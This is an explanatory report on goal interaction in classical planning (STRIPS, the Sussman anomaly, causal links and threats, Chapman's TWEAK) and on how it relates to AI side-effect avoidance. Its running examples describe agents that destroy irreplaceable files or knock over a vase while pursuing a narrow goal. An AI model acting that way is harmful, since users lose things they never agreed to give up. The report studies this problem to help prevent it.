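# Goal interaction in classical planning and the avoidance of side effects by AI agents

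## Goals, actions and side effects

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out, before acting, a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. Many goals have several parts, and the steps an agent takes for one part can undo another. A robot that has to wash the floor and take out the rubbish will dirty the floor again if it washes first and then crosses the wet floor with the bin. Planning researchers of the 1970s to 1990s studied this as goal interaction and developed exact methods for finding and repairing it.

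Newer research on AI safety deals with a different kind of damage, in which the agent achieves its whole goal but spoils something that the goal doesn't cover. Researchers call such changes side effects. The problem seems similar to interference between subgoals, since in both cases an action makes false a fact that somebody needed to stay true. It is less clear whether a theory of how an agent's own subgoals interfere with each other also helps with damage to things outside its goal.

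Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, assumed that it does. They extended planners' existing mechanisms for handling subgoal interactions to detect harm as well. In one of their motivating examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steam roller, some tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it never copied to tape. A version of the disk example with only two files is small enough to write out in full.

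### States, actions and plans

Suppose the disk holds a paper and a video, and only the video has a backup. The agent has to free some space, and it succeeds once at least one of the two files is off the disk.

Planners describe a situation like this with fluents, which are facts about the world that actions can make true or false. This example needs five: *paper on disk*, *video on disk*, *paper backed up*, *video backed up* and *space free*. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and any fluent missing from the set is false. The starting state is {*paper on disk*, *video on disk*, *video backed up*}. The goal is also a set of fluents, here {*space free*}. Any state that contains the goal counts as success, whichever other fluents it contains.

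An action consists of three lists: its preconditions (what must be true before the agent can perform it), the facts it adds, and the facts it deletes. The format goes back to the Stanford Research Institute, where Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem-solving program for a robot. Planners still use the program's name for the format. In the notation of Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, performing action $a$ in state $s$ gives the new state

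$$\delta(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{Pre}(a) \subseteq s,$$

and is undefined otherwise. In words: check that the preconditions hold, strike out everything on the delete list, then write in everything on the add list. The disk agent has five actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete paper | *paper on disk* | *space free* | *paper on disk* |
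| Delete video | *video on disk* | *space free* | *video on disk* |
| Back up paper | *paper on disk* | *paper backed up* | nothing |
| Recover paper | *paper backed up* | *paper on disk* | *space free*, if the video is on the disk |
| Recover video | *video backed up* | *video on disk* | *space free*, if the paper is on the disk |

No action has *paper backed up* on its delete list, so the agent cannot undo a backup. It can undo a deletion only if a backup exists. The "if" in the two recovery rows goes slightly beyond basic STRIPS, in which an action always has the same effects. Weld and Etzioni used a richer action language that allows conditional effects.

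A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state contains the goal. For example, in the sequence "back up paper, delete paper", the backup requires *paper on disk*, which is true at the start, and adds *paper backed up*. The deletion then removes *paper on disk* and adds *space free*. The goal now holds, so the sequence is a plan. The reverse order would fail because the deletion would remove *paper on disk* before the backup. Planners record this kind of dependency as a causal link, and a step that could break the link is called a threat.

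Classical planning adds strong assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni list. The agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, and only its actions change anything. Each action is indivisible and has completely predictable effects. Real disks do not meet these assumptions, because other users save files and backups fail. But the assumptions make changes easy to attribute, since the agent must have caused any difference between the first state and the last.

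### What an action leaves alone

The row for "delete paper" in the table does not list the video, so a reader will assume that the video survives. A STRIPS planner does the same under the frame assumption, which holds that anything an action does not list as an effect stays as it was.

Ordinary logic does not supply the assumption that an action leaves everything else unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows this with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule says that moving an object preserves its colour. One remedy is to write a separate rule, a frame axiom, for each property that each action leaves alone. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties,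 this requires almost $M \times N$ extra rules. The toy disk example has 25 pairs of an action and a fluent, and in 16 of them the action leaves the fluent alone.

Green's system needed an explicit axiom stating that objects stay put when the robot moves, and after every move it might have to prove again that some box was still where it had been. To avoid this burden, Nilsson and Fikes later named only the relations that an operator affects and assumed that all the others remain valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the frame problem, in this narrow technical sense, as more or less solved.

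However, the assumption is reliable only if the lists are complete. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard while a spoon is resting in the cup. If the action's description includes the cup but not the spoon, the planner will still treat the spoon as being in the cupboard. The disk example avoids this problem because its table is stipulated to be complete, so nothing that goes wrong there can be due to missing knowledge.

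### Goals as rewards

Much of the recent work on side effects uses a different formalism, the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The environment responds with a new state $s'$ and a number $r$, the reward, with probability $p(s', r \mid s, a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's choice of action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come, and usually later rewards count for less:

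$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Classical planning is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1 and the only reward comes from reaching the goal.

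*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises designers to choose a reward that conveys what they want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should get its reward for winning. If it also got some for capturing pieces, it might find ways to capture pieces and lose the game. This advice works well for chess, where the program's moves affect nothing outside the game. It works less well for the disk, because a reward for free space is the same whichever file the agent deletes.

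### The vase nobody mentioned

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of the problem. A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over because going straight through is faster, even if it is otherwise well designed.

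A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. The agent might then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. The designer wanted something closer to "move the box, subject to common-sense constraints", but the reward left out the constraints.

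Amodei and colleagues argue for a general remedy, rather than leaving each designer to list the side effects of each task, because side effects are more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the world may already be close to how people want it, and a disruption moves it away from that state. This seems right as a rule of thumb for a furnished room, but less so for a room that someone has asked the robot to clear. They concede that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided.

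Later papers distinguish between kinds of side effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, emphasizes effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. Its test for them is inspired by Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and can easily get one permanently stuck. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) sorts side effects by severity, from those a user can ignore to safety-critical failures, and by whether the agent can avoid them. For example, a robot that has to push a box over a rug may dirty the rug however carefully it pushes.

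For planners, Klassen and colleagues give a definition that leaves severity out. A side effect of a plan is any change to the state that results from carrying out the plan and "was not prescribed explicitly as part of the goal." With fluents this becomes an exact test. Compare the last state with the first. A fluent that was false and is now true is a side effect unless the goal asked for it, and so is the falsehood of a fluent that was true and is now false. (Goals in STRIPS only ever ask for facts to be true, so the second case needs no exception.)

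The definition does not distinguish good side effects from bad ones, and Klassen and colleagues think that whether a side effect is good often depends on whose point of view is taken. Their example is a plan that leaves a screwdriver in the robot's possession, which may suit the robot but inconvenience others who need it. What counts as a side effect also depends on which fluents the designer includes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in an argument recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. If facts about fridgeons count, switching off the fridge changes a huge number of facts. Nobody would put fridgeons in a planning domain, but it is hard to state a principle that excludes them and keeps the vase.

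In practice, planners have had the opposite problem of too few fluents. Klassen and colleagues observe that classical planning research largely overlooked incomplete goals. They suggest this is because people typically write planning domains by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent a side effect. If the domain has no fluent for the vase, no plan has a side effect on it by the definition above. Klassen and colleagues expect incomplete goals to become a pressing issue as planners use broader domain descriptions, perhaps learned from data.

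The frame assumption is a default about what will happen, so it doesn't give a planner any reason to avoid side effects. It lets the planner predict that the video will survive the deletion of the paper, but not that a plan under which the paper also survives would be better. Even an agent with a perfect solution to the frame problem would carry out a plan after predicting exactly what it would destroy. Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that side effects seem intuitively related to the frame problem. The two are similar in that both involve too many things to list, and so both need a default for whatever isn't mentioned.

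### Three plans for the disk

The disk agent can reach its goal in several ways. For example, Plan A deletes the paper, Plan B deletes the video, and Plan C backs up the paper and then deletes it.

| Plan | Steps | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | delete paper | *video on disk*, *video backed up*, *space free* |
| B | delete video | *paper on disk*, *video backed up*, *space free* |
| C | back up paper, delete paper | *video on disk*, *paper backed up*, *video backed up*, *space free* |

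*Space free* is true at the end of all three plans, so they satisfy the goal equally well. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will return A or B, and the problem contains no basis for choosing between them. It will never return C, which includes an extra step that the goal does not require. Discounting gives a reward-maximising agent the same preference, because under C the reward arrives one step later.

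The person who wrote the paper would see a large difference between plans A and C. The theory of goal interaction also distinguishes them, in a sense, but for a different reason. While building plan C, a planner keeps *paper on disk* true until the backup has happened, because the backup step needs that fact. In plan A the same action deletes the same fact, and the planner allows it because no later step needs the paper. A planner protects only the facts that its plan uses. In plan A, a reason to protect the paper would have to come from outside the goal, such as a written rule or an impact penalty that lowers the agent's reward when it changes the world.

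## How planners find and remove interference between subgoals

Under Plan C, a copy of the paper survives only because the backup comes before the deletion. Early planning programs often failed to find orderings like this one. The problem that made this difficulty famous involves only three toy blocks.

### The Sussman anomaly

Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal has two subgoals, *A on B* and *B on C*, so the finished tower has A at the top and C at the bottom. The hand can build the tower in three moves by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

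A program that finishes one subgoal before starting the other will miss this plan. If it starts with *A on B*, it moves C to the table and A onto B. It then has to take A off B before it can move B onto C. If it starts with *B on C*, it needs only one move, because B and C are both clear. But A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and the program has to take B off C to reach A.

Researchers named the problem after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER had trouble with it, but Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, credits the problem to Allen Brown.

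STRIPS does reach the goal, but indirectly. In *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, Tate traces its steps. It clears A and puts A on B, then clears B without detecting that this undoes the first subgoal, and puts B on C. At the end it finds that *A on B* is false and achieves it again. The plan has five steps, and starting with the other subgoal makes it even longer.

With blocks, the detour only wastes effort, because the hand can always put a block back. Tate points out that steps in other problems can't always be undone, and gives the example of swapping the values of two registers in a computer. Once a program has copied the first register into the second, the second register's old value is gone, and repeating steps won't recover it. The same kind of loss occurs in the disk example if the agent deletes the paper before backing it up.

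### Protection, reordering and regression

HACKER wrote small programs for stacking blocks and debugged them. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) presents it as a problem solver that improves with practice because it keeps and reuses the procedures it has written. Its important feature for goal interaction was protection. After achieving a subgoal, HACKER marked it as protected until the other subgoals were complete, and raised an error for any action that would make it false.

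Sussman's *Progress Report* describes a case in which HACKER has to build the same tower of A on B on C. HACKER puts A on B and protects that fact. It must then clear B before lifting it, so it tries to put A on the table and gets the error "PROTECTION VIOLATION (ON A B)". HACKER goes back through the chain of calls that led to the error and looks for an alternative. There isn't one, because the hand can't lift B while A is on it, and moving A anywhere would take it off B. HACKER can only change the order of the two subgoals, so it rewrites its program to put B on C first.

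Reversing the order works if all three blocks start on the table, but in the anomaly it produces a second violation. According to Tate, HACKER then allows the violation and gets the same result as STRIPS. Chapman traces this failure to the way HACKER organised its programs. Each subgoal had its own subroutine, and the debugger could swap whole subroutines but not split them. In the three-move plan, the move for *B on C* has to come between the two moves for *A on B*. Sussman described a fix that moved a single step from one subroutine to another, but he considered it a "hack".

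Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, can make this kind of change. Tate calls the time during which an achieved subgoal must stay true its holding period. The program keeps a table with a column for each subgoal and a row for each situation, and enters a tick if the subgoal is true and a cross if it is not (Tate, 1974, *INTERPLAN*). A cross in a protected column, followed by a tick in a later one, means that achieving the later subgoal has broken the earlier one. INTERPLAN can then reverse the order of the two main subgoals, or it can move only the precondition that did the damage and achieve it immediately before the protected subgoal.

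On the anomaly, INTERPLAN begins with *A on B* and finds that clearing B for the next move undoes it. Achieving *B clear* earlier would not help, because B is clear at the start, so the program reverses the subgoals. It puts B on C, then finds that clearing A undoes *B on C*. A is not clear at the start, so INTERPLAN moves *A clear* to the front. It then clears A, puts B on C and puts A on B, which is the three-move plan. The run took 2.1 seconds of computer time.

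Other researchers looked for the right place to insert a new step. David Warren's WARPLAN, also from 1974, searched backwards from the end of the plan for a position where no later step would destroy the new step's effect. Richard Waldinger generalised this by working out what the goal turns into at each earlier position, a technique known as goal regression. For a set of goals $G$ and a STRIPS action $a$, the facts that must hold before $a$ so that $G$ holds after it are

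$$R(G,a) = \mathrm{Pre}(a) \cup (G \setminus \mathrm{Add}(a)) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{Del}(a) \cap G = \emptyset.$$

Regressing a set of goals through an action gives the conditions that must hold before the action for all the goals to hold after it. These conditions are the action's preconditions and every goal that the action doesn't achieve itself. If the action deletes one of the goals, the result is undefined, because that goal will be false after the action whatever was true before it.

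Suppose the plan so far is to move C to the table and then A onto B. Moving B onto C at the end would break *A on B*. The planner therefore passes the pair {*A on B*, *B on C*} back through the move of A onto B and gets {*A on table*, *A clear*, *B clear*, *B on C*}. Just before that move, only *B on C* is false, and moving B onto C then doesn't change the other three facts. This again gives the three-move plan.

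Waldinger's planner also allowed effects that depend on the situation, like those of the two recovery actions in the disk example. Chapman has reservations about the method because it needs a completely ordered plan, since otherwise there is no single previous step to pass a goal through, and because Waldinger doesn't say how to compute the regression for actions in general.

### Links and threats

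All these programs kept their steps in a complete order and rearranged it when something went wrong. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, from 1975, left the order open until there was a reason to settle it. For example, somebody planning a trip abroad needs a ticket and a guidebook but doesn't have to decide yet which to buy first. Tate's next planner, NONLIN, kept track of different effects than NOAH did and added the causal link. By the early 1990s researchers had combined these ideas into a compact method called partial-order planning.

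A plan under construction now has three parts:

- a set of actions;
- a set $O$ of ordering constraints, each of which puts one action before another;
- a set of causal links.

A link $a_p \xrightarrow{Q} a_c$ records that the producer $a_p$ makes the fact $Q$ true and that the consumer $a_c$ needs it. The planner protects $Q$ only between these two actions. An action $a_t$ threatens the link if it has $Q$ on its delete list and $a_p < a_t < a_c$ is consistent with the ordering constraints.

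In the disk example, if the goal includes both *space free* and *paper backed up*, the plan contains "back up paper" and "delete paper", in no set order yet. The backup needs *paper on disk*, which is true at the start, so there is a link from the start to the backup. The deletion is a threat to this link because it has *paper on disk* on its delete list and could still come before the backup. The planner removes the threat by ordering the deletion after the backup. "Delete video" wouldn't threaten the link in any position, because it doesn't delete *paper on disk*.

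It is convenient to treat the initial state and the goal as actions too. "Start" has no preconditions and adds every fact that is true initially. "End" has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. The planner begins with these two actions and a list of open conditions, which are preconditions that no link yet supports. It then repeats the following steps:

1. If there are no open conditions left, return the plan.
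2. Pick an open condition $Q$ that some action $a_c$ needs.
3. Choose an action $a_p$ that adds $Q$. It may already be in the plan, or it may be new. Record the link from $a_p$ to $a_c$, and order $a_p$ before $a_c$. A new action must also come after the start and before the end.
4. Take $Q$ off the list. If $a_p$ is new, put its preconditions on the list.
5. For every threat to a link, choose an order that puts the threat before the producer or after the consumer. If both contradict the existing constraints, this attempt has failed.

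After a failure, the planner goes back to an earlier choice in step 3 or step 5 and tries another option. It never needs to reconsider which condition it picked in step 2, because it must eventually deal with every open condition. A poor pick can still make the search much longer.

### The anomaly solved without undoing anything

Three actions matter for the anomaly: moving A from the table onto B ("move A"), moving B from the table onto C ("move B"), and moving C from A to the table ("move C").

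| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | *A on table*, *A clear*, *B clear* | *A on B* | *A on table*, *B clear* |
| Move B | *B on table*, *B clear*, *C clear* | *B on C* | *B on table*, *C clear* |
| Move C | *C on A*, *C clear* | *C on table*, *A clear* | *C on A* |

The open conditions are initially *A on B* and *B on C*. Suppose the planner picks *B on C*. It adds move B, links it to the end, and gains three new open conditions. One of them is *B clear*, which is true at the start, so the planner links the start to move B.

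Next the planner picks *A on B* and adds move A. Both moves must come before the end, but their order isn't set yet. Move A deletes *B clear*, so it threatens the link from the start to move B. Move A can't come before the start, so the planner orders it after move B. HACKER would have had to swap two subroutines at this point, but this planner adds a single ordering constraint and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

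Five conditions are still open. Four of them are true at the start, and the planner can link them directly. The exception is *A clear*, since C is on A, so the planner adds move C and links it to move A. Move C itself needs *C clear*, which is true at the start, but move B deletes that fact and could still come first. The planner removes this second threat by ordering move B after move C. The finished plan has ten links:

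| Fact | Producer | Consumer | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B on C* | move B | end | none |
| *A on B* | move A | end | none |
| *B clear* | start | move B | move A |
| *B on table* | start | move B | none |
| *C clear* | start | move B | none |
| *A on table* | start | move A | none |
| *B clear* | start | move A | none |
| *A clear* | move C | move A | none |
| *C on A* | start | move C | none |
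| *C clear* | start | move C | move B |

The two constraints leave C, B, A as the only possible order. Chapman's planner, TWEAK, removes the same two threats when run on the anomaly. The planner worked on *B on C* before *A on B*, but its plan doesn't require the robot to finish the first subgoal before starting on the second.

### Ways to repair a threat

Both threats in the anomaly had to move later, which is called promotion. The opposite repair, demotion, puts the threat before the link's producer. (Confusingly, Tate used "promote" for achieving a precondition earlier.) The robot that has to wash the floor and take out the rubbish needs a demotion. Washing achieves *floor clean*, which must still hold at the end of the plan, so carrying the bin across the wet floor is a threat. The robot can't carry the bin out after the plan ends, so it has to do so before washing.

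Sometimes reordering the actions can't remove the interference. Practical planners describe actions with variables, so the disk agent would have a single action "delete $f$", where $f$ can be any file. Suppose the goal is to have *space free* and *paper on disk*. The second fact is true at the start and must be true at the end, so its link covers the entire plan. If $f$ is the paper, the deletion breaks this link no matter when it happens. The planner can repair this by requiring $f$ and the paper to be different files, which leaves only the video. Chapman calls this separation and thinks that TWEAK may have been the first planner to use it. Some later planners instead ignore a possible threat of this kind until another decision forces $f$ to be the paper.

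One example illustrates the two remaining repairs. Suppose the disk agent has carried out plan C, and the user now wants the paper back without giving up the free space. The starting state is {*video on disk*, *paper backed up*, *video backed up*, *space free*}, and the goal is {*paper on disk*, *space free*}. The agent has to recover the paper, but recovery deletes *space free* if the video is on the disk. The link protecting *space free* again covers the whole plan, so moving the recovery doesn't help.

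The agent could recover the paper and then delete the video, which makes *space free* true again. Chapman calls a step that restores a fact this way a white knight. The agent could instead delete the video first, so that the condition "if the video is on the disk" is false and recovering the paper no longer affects the free space. This is called confrontation, and planners can use it whenever the damaging effect is conditional. To confront a threat, the planner gives the threatening action an extra precondition, here that the video is *not* on the disk, and adds that precondition to the list of open conditions. Weld and Etzioni also use confrontation to enforce dont-disturb constraints, which forbid any action from newly breaking a stated condition.

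Both repairs use the same two actions and lead to the same final state, in which the video is off the disk.

Confrontation can be selective. In a common textbook example, a briefcase contains a pay cheque, and the goal is to have the briefcase at the office and the cheque at home. Moving the briefcase also moves everything inside it. To keep the cheque at home, the planner adds only the precondition that the cheque is not in the briefcase. The finished plan takes the cheque out first, and anything else in the briefcase can go to the office.

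HACKER had another repair that, according to Chapman, appears in no other planner. If two steps each destroyed the other's result, it replaced them with a single step that did both jobs. This seems to have worked only for making room for two blocks on top of a third. Chapman argues that simply removing the threatening step gains nothing, because the planner added the step to achieve something, and if the goal can be achieved without it, the search will find that plan anyway.

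### What must be true in an unfinished plan

A planner that leaves the order of its steps open can't simulate its plan to see what will be true at a given point. It could try every possible order, but ten steps with no ordering constraints can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Chapman's main result is a test that determines what will be true without trying every order.

He calls a fully ordered version of the plan, with an object chosen for every variable, a completion. A fact is necessarily true at some point if it is true there in every completion, and possibly true if it is true there in at least one. His modal truth criterion states that a fact $p$ is necessarily true at a point $s$ exactly when two conditions hold:

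- At $s$ itself, or at some point that necessarily comes before it, the initial state or a step necessarily makes $p$ true.
- Take any step that might come before $s$ and might make $p$ false. Between that step and $s$ there is necessarily another step, a white knight, which makes $p$ true again in every case where the first step made it false.

Chapman's other two roles are the establisher, which is the point where $p$ becomes true, and the clobberer, which is a step that would make $p$ false if no white knight came after it.

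The criterion would be wrong without the white-knight clause. Suppose the paper and the video both have backups, and a plan deletes some file $f$ and then recovers the same file. The paper will be on the disk at the end, although no single step guarantees it, because the recovery restores the paper if $f$ is the paper, and the paper stays on the disk throughout if $f$ is the video. Planners can usually do without the clause, because they can make the white knight the producer of a new link and drop the old one. Chapman calls the manoeuvre "pretty useless" for building plans, and TWEAK never uses it.

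The clause matters even when there are no variables. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, give an example by Mark Drummond that can be put in everyday terms. Two errands each involve opening the same window and later closing it, and the steps of one errand can fall anywhere among the steps of the other. All six possible orders end with somebody closing the window. But neither closing step is a safe producer for a link to the end, because the other errand's opening step might come after it. A planner without white knights therefore has to finish one errand before it starts the other, which works but restricts the order more than necessary. Kambhampati and Nau add that Tate's NONLIN already had a clause of this kind, though only for plans without variables.

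Chapman turned the criterion into a planning procedure, TWEAK, which adds whatever steps or orderings the criterion requires. Since the criterion covers every way a fact can be necessarily true, he could prove that TWEAK's plans always work and that TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists. If none exists, it may run forever.

Kambhampati and Nau show that Chapman was wrong to claim that swapping "necessarily" and "possibly" throughout the criterion gives a correct test for possible truth. Suppose A is on the table, and a plan contains two unordered steps, one that moves A onto B and one that moves A from B back to the table. The move off B can't run first, because A isn't on B yet, so the only order that can run leaves A on the table. But by Chapman's test, A might end up on B, because the move onto B might come last.

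Necessary truth doesn't have this problem if the planner also applies the test to every precondition of every step. If all the preconditions are necessarily true, every order can run. With possible truth, each precondition might hold in some order even if no single order satisfies them all. Kambhampati and Nau prove that deciding possible truth is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can decide it in time polynomial in the size of the plan.

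### What the checking costs

Finding threats takes fairly little computation. A plan with $n$ actions has at most on the order of $n^2$ links, and each action might threaten each link, which gives at most about $n^3$ pairs. The planner only has to compare each new link with the $n$ actions and each new action with the existing links. In the anomaly, three moves and ten links make 30 pairs, two of which were threats.

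A planner spends most of its time searching. If it has $b$ options at each choice and needs $k$ choices to complete a plan, it may have to examine about $b^k$ partial plans. Partial-order planning helps by keeping $b$ small. At each step it picks one condition and considers only the actions that add it. A planner that works backwards through complete states has to consider every action that adds any of its current goals.

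Chapman proved that with conditional effects, deciding whether a fact is necessarily true in a partially ordered plan is NP-hard. He concluded that efficient general planning with richer actions was probably impossible. Kambhampati and Nau accept the theorem but not the conclusion, because a planner only has to add enough constraints to make the facts it needs true, not decide what is true in an arbitrary unfinished plan. It can check the result by simulating any one completion of the plan. UCPOP, a partial-order planner that handles conditional effects with confrontation, needs only polynomial time for each partial plan.

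Some difficulty remains, because every threat that the planner can move or confront adds a choice, so it may have to look at more partial plans. But total-order planners also have to search, and Kambhampati and Nau see no reason why partial-order planners should handle richer actions less well. They think the misunderstanding slowed research on such actions.

Another limitation is that the definition of a threat considers only one action at a time. This is enough for basic STRIPS actions, because each deletes a fixed list of facts, but Chapman describes a case where it fails. An unordered plan puts three blocks on block D, which has room for only two. Each move requires at least one free space. No single move uses up both spaces, so none counts as a threat to another, yet whichever two moves come first will block the third. The disk example would have the same problem if it counted megabytes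 instead of using the single fluent *space free*, because two downloads might each fit on the disk alone but not together. Chapman considers these restrictions serious enough to make TWEAK "almost useless as a real-world planner". For countable resources like space, he suggests a separate test that subtracts everything other steps might use up before the point in question.

### When one subgoal at a time is enough

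Many problems can be solved without these methods. INTERPLAN assumed that it could achieve goals in the order given, which Tate calls a very powerful heuristic, and dropped the assumption only when it found a contradiction. Richard Korf's *Planning as Search* (1987) defines subgoals as serializable if an agent can achieve them one after another, in some order, without ever breaking one it has already achieved. They are non-serializable if every order forces the agent to break one temporarily, as often happens with Rubik's Cube, where solving the next piece means disturbing the finished ones.

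The Sussman anomaly shows that the existence of a good order for the subgoals may not be much help. The three-move plan achieves *B on C* first and keeps it true. But this order works only if C is already on the table when B moves, and a program working only on *B on C* doesn't need to put C there to achieve that subgoal.

The disk goal {*space free*, *paper backed up*} has a similar problem. An agent that backs up the paper first can then delete either file. If it frees space first, it must delete the video, because deleting the paper would make the backup impossible. Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld, in *Characterizing Subgoal Interactions for Planning* (1993), distinguished problems in which any order of subgoals works from problems in which many orders fail. They argued that the difference depends partly on the planner. A partial-order planner can work on *space free* first and choose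 to delete the paper, because the plan doesn't yet specify when the deletion will happen. When the planner adds the backup, it detects that the deletion threatens *paper on disk*, which the backup requires, and orders the deletion after the backup.

Even so, most later planners gave up explicit links. Chapman had remarked in 1985 that search control was the least understood part of planning, and searching through complete states turned out to have an advantage there. Around 2000, planners such as HSP and FF estimated how far a state is from the goal by ignoring the facts that actions delete. In the anomaly, a shortest plan that ignores deletions has two moves left after C goes to the table, but three if B goes onto C first, so the estimate favours the right opening move. A partial plan has no single current state from which to calculate such an estimate. State-space planners also don't need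 to look for threats, because a fact that an action has deleted is missing from the next state. They output a sequence of actions with no record of which step needed which fact, although the links are easy to work out afterwards.

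## What planners leave unprotected

A planner that looks for threats can protect every effect of every step, or only the effects that a later step needs. Researchers in the 1970s built both kinds, but neither would protect the paper in the disk example.

### Guarding every effect, or only the useful ones

NOAH, a planner that left steps unordered until there was a reason to order them, protected every effect. Tate (1983) explains in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* that NOAH kept a table of all the changes each step made, searched it for unordered steps with contradictory effects, and tried to correct these clashes, including many that had no bearing on whether the plan would work. According to Tate, this excluded a large class of solvable problems, especially in realistic domains, where actions have many effects.

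Suppose the disk in the example also has an indicator light that a backup turns on and a deletion turns off, and nobody cares about the light. Plan C backs up the paper and then deletes it, so its second step undoes an effect of its first. Reversing the steps doesn't help, because the backup would then undo an effect of the deletion. A planner that insisted on keeping every effect would therefore have to reject plan C. It would accept plan A, which only deletes the paper, because a plan with one step can't undo the effects of another step. NOAH compared the effects of steps with each other, so it would not detect the loss of a paper that was on the disk before any step ran.

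Tate's NONLIN protected much less. Its main table, the Goal Structure, recorded which facts had to be true at each point in the plan and which steps could make them true. When a step achieved a subgoal, only the effect that achieved it went into this table. Effects that no step used "could be contradicted without the planner worrying." A second table recorded all the effects, but NONLIN used it to work out what was true at a given point, not to look for interference. NONLIN therefore had the information to predict that a plan would destroy a file, but its check for interference was designed not to use that information.

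Tate thought a planner could also protect too little. David Wilkins's SIPE checked for interference only with the main purpose of each part of a plan, which Tate called "probably a move too far in the other direction." Tate's standard was whether the finished plan would work, and by that standard NONLIN's choice seems right.

### No threat in plan A

A causal-link planner adds steps only to meet open conditions, so every link belongs to a chain that ends at the goal, and the planner does not protect facts outside these chains.

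Plan A has two links. One runs from the start to the deletion and protects *paper on disk*, because the agent can't delete a file that isn't there. The other runs from the deletion to the end and protects *space free*. The deletion makes *paper on disk* false, but it can't fall between the first link's producer and consumer because it is the consumer.

| Plan | Links | Threats to remove | The paper at the end |
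|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete paper | 2 | 0 | lost |
| B: delete video | 2 | 0 | on the disk |
| C: back up paper, delete paper | 3 | 1 | in the backup |

Plan C's extra link and its threat both come from the backup, which has to happen before the deletion. Plan C is the only plan with a threat, yet it saves the paper, so the number of threats in a plan doesn't indicate how much damage the plan does.

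Wellman and Doyle, in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argue that goals, as planners usually understand them, are not enough for choosing actions. They interpret goals as preferences, which Wellman describes as statements about what is preferable, "all else equal". The goal *space free* then means that a state with free space is better than an otherwise identical state without it. But after plan A the paper is also gone, so the goal alone doesn't settle whether carrying out plan A is better than doing nothing. The same is true of plans B and C, since each also takes a file off the disk. This interpretation keeps a planner from treating a plan as an improvement just because it achieves the goal, but somebody still has to add a preference for keeping the paper.

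### Goals to keep what one already has

Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, studied planners that have many goals at once and can form new ones. According to Auxier's summary of a 1980 paper by Wilensky, goals can relate to each other in five ways. The disk examples in the table are new to this report.

| Relation | Meaning | Disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | One planner's goals interfere with each other | A user wants free space and wants both files on the disk |
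| Competition | Different planners' goals interfere | One user wants space, and another wants both files to stay |
| Overlap | One planner's goals help each other | A copy of the paper serves as a backup and as something to send to an editor |
| Concord | Different planners' goals help each other | Two users both want free space |
| Subsumption | One state makes a recurring goal easier to achieve | A nightly backup makes every later deletion safer |

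A causal-link planner handles only conflicts among the conditions that its given goal requires. Carbonell (1982) complained in *Where Do Goals Come From* that the planning programs of the time did nothing until they were given a goal, pursued only that goal, and then went idle again.

*A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations* (Wilensky, 1981) describes PANDORA, a program that was meant to detect its own goals. One component proposes a plan and another simulates it in a hypothetical world. A third, the goal detector, checks the simulation for states that are undesirable for the planner. For example, if the planner sees a boulder rolling towards it and projects that their paths will cross, it should form a preservation goal, which is a goal to keep an existing fact true. A preservation goal can protect a fact that no step of the current plan needs, which a causal link can't do.

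In Wilensky's main example, John is about to fetch his newspaper when he notices it's raining. The plan conflicts with his goal of staying dry. He can't find his raincoat, so he sends his dog Fido.

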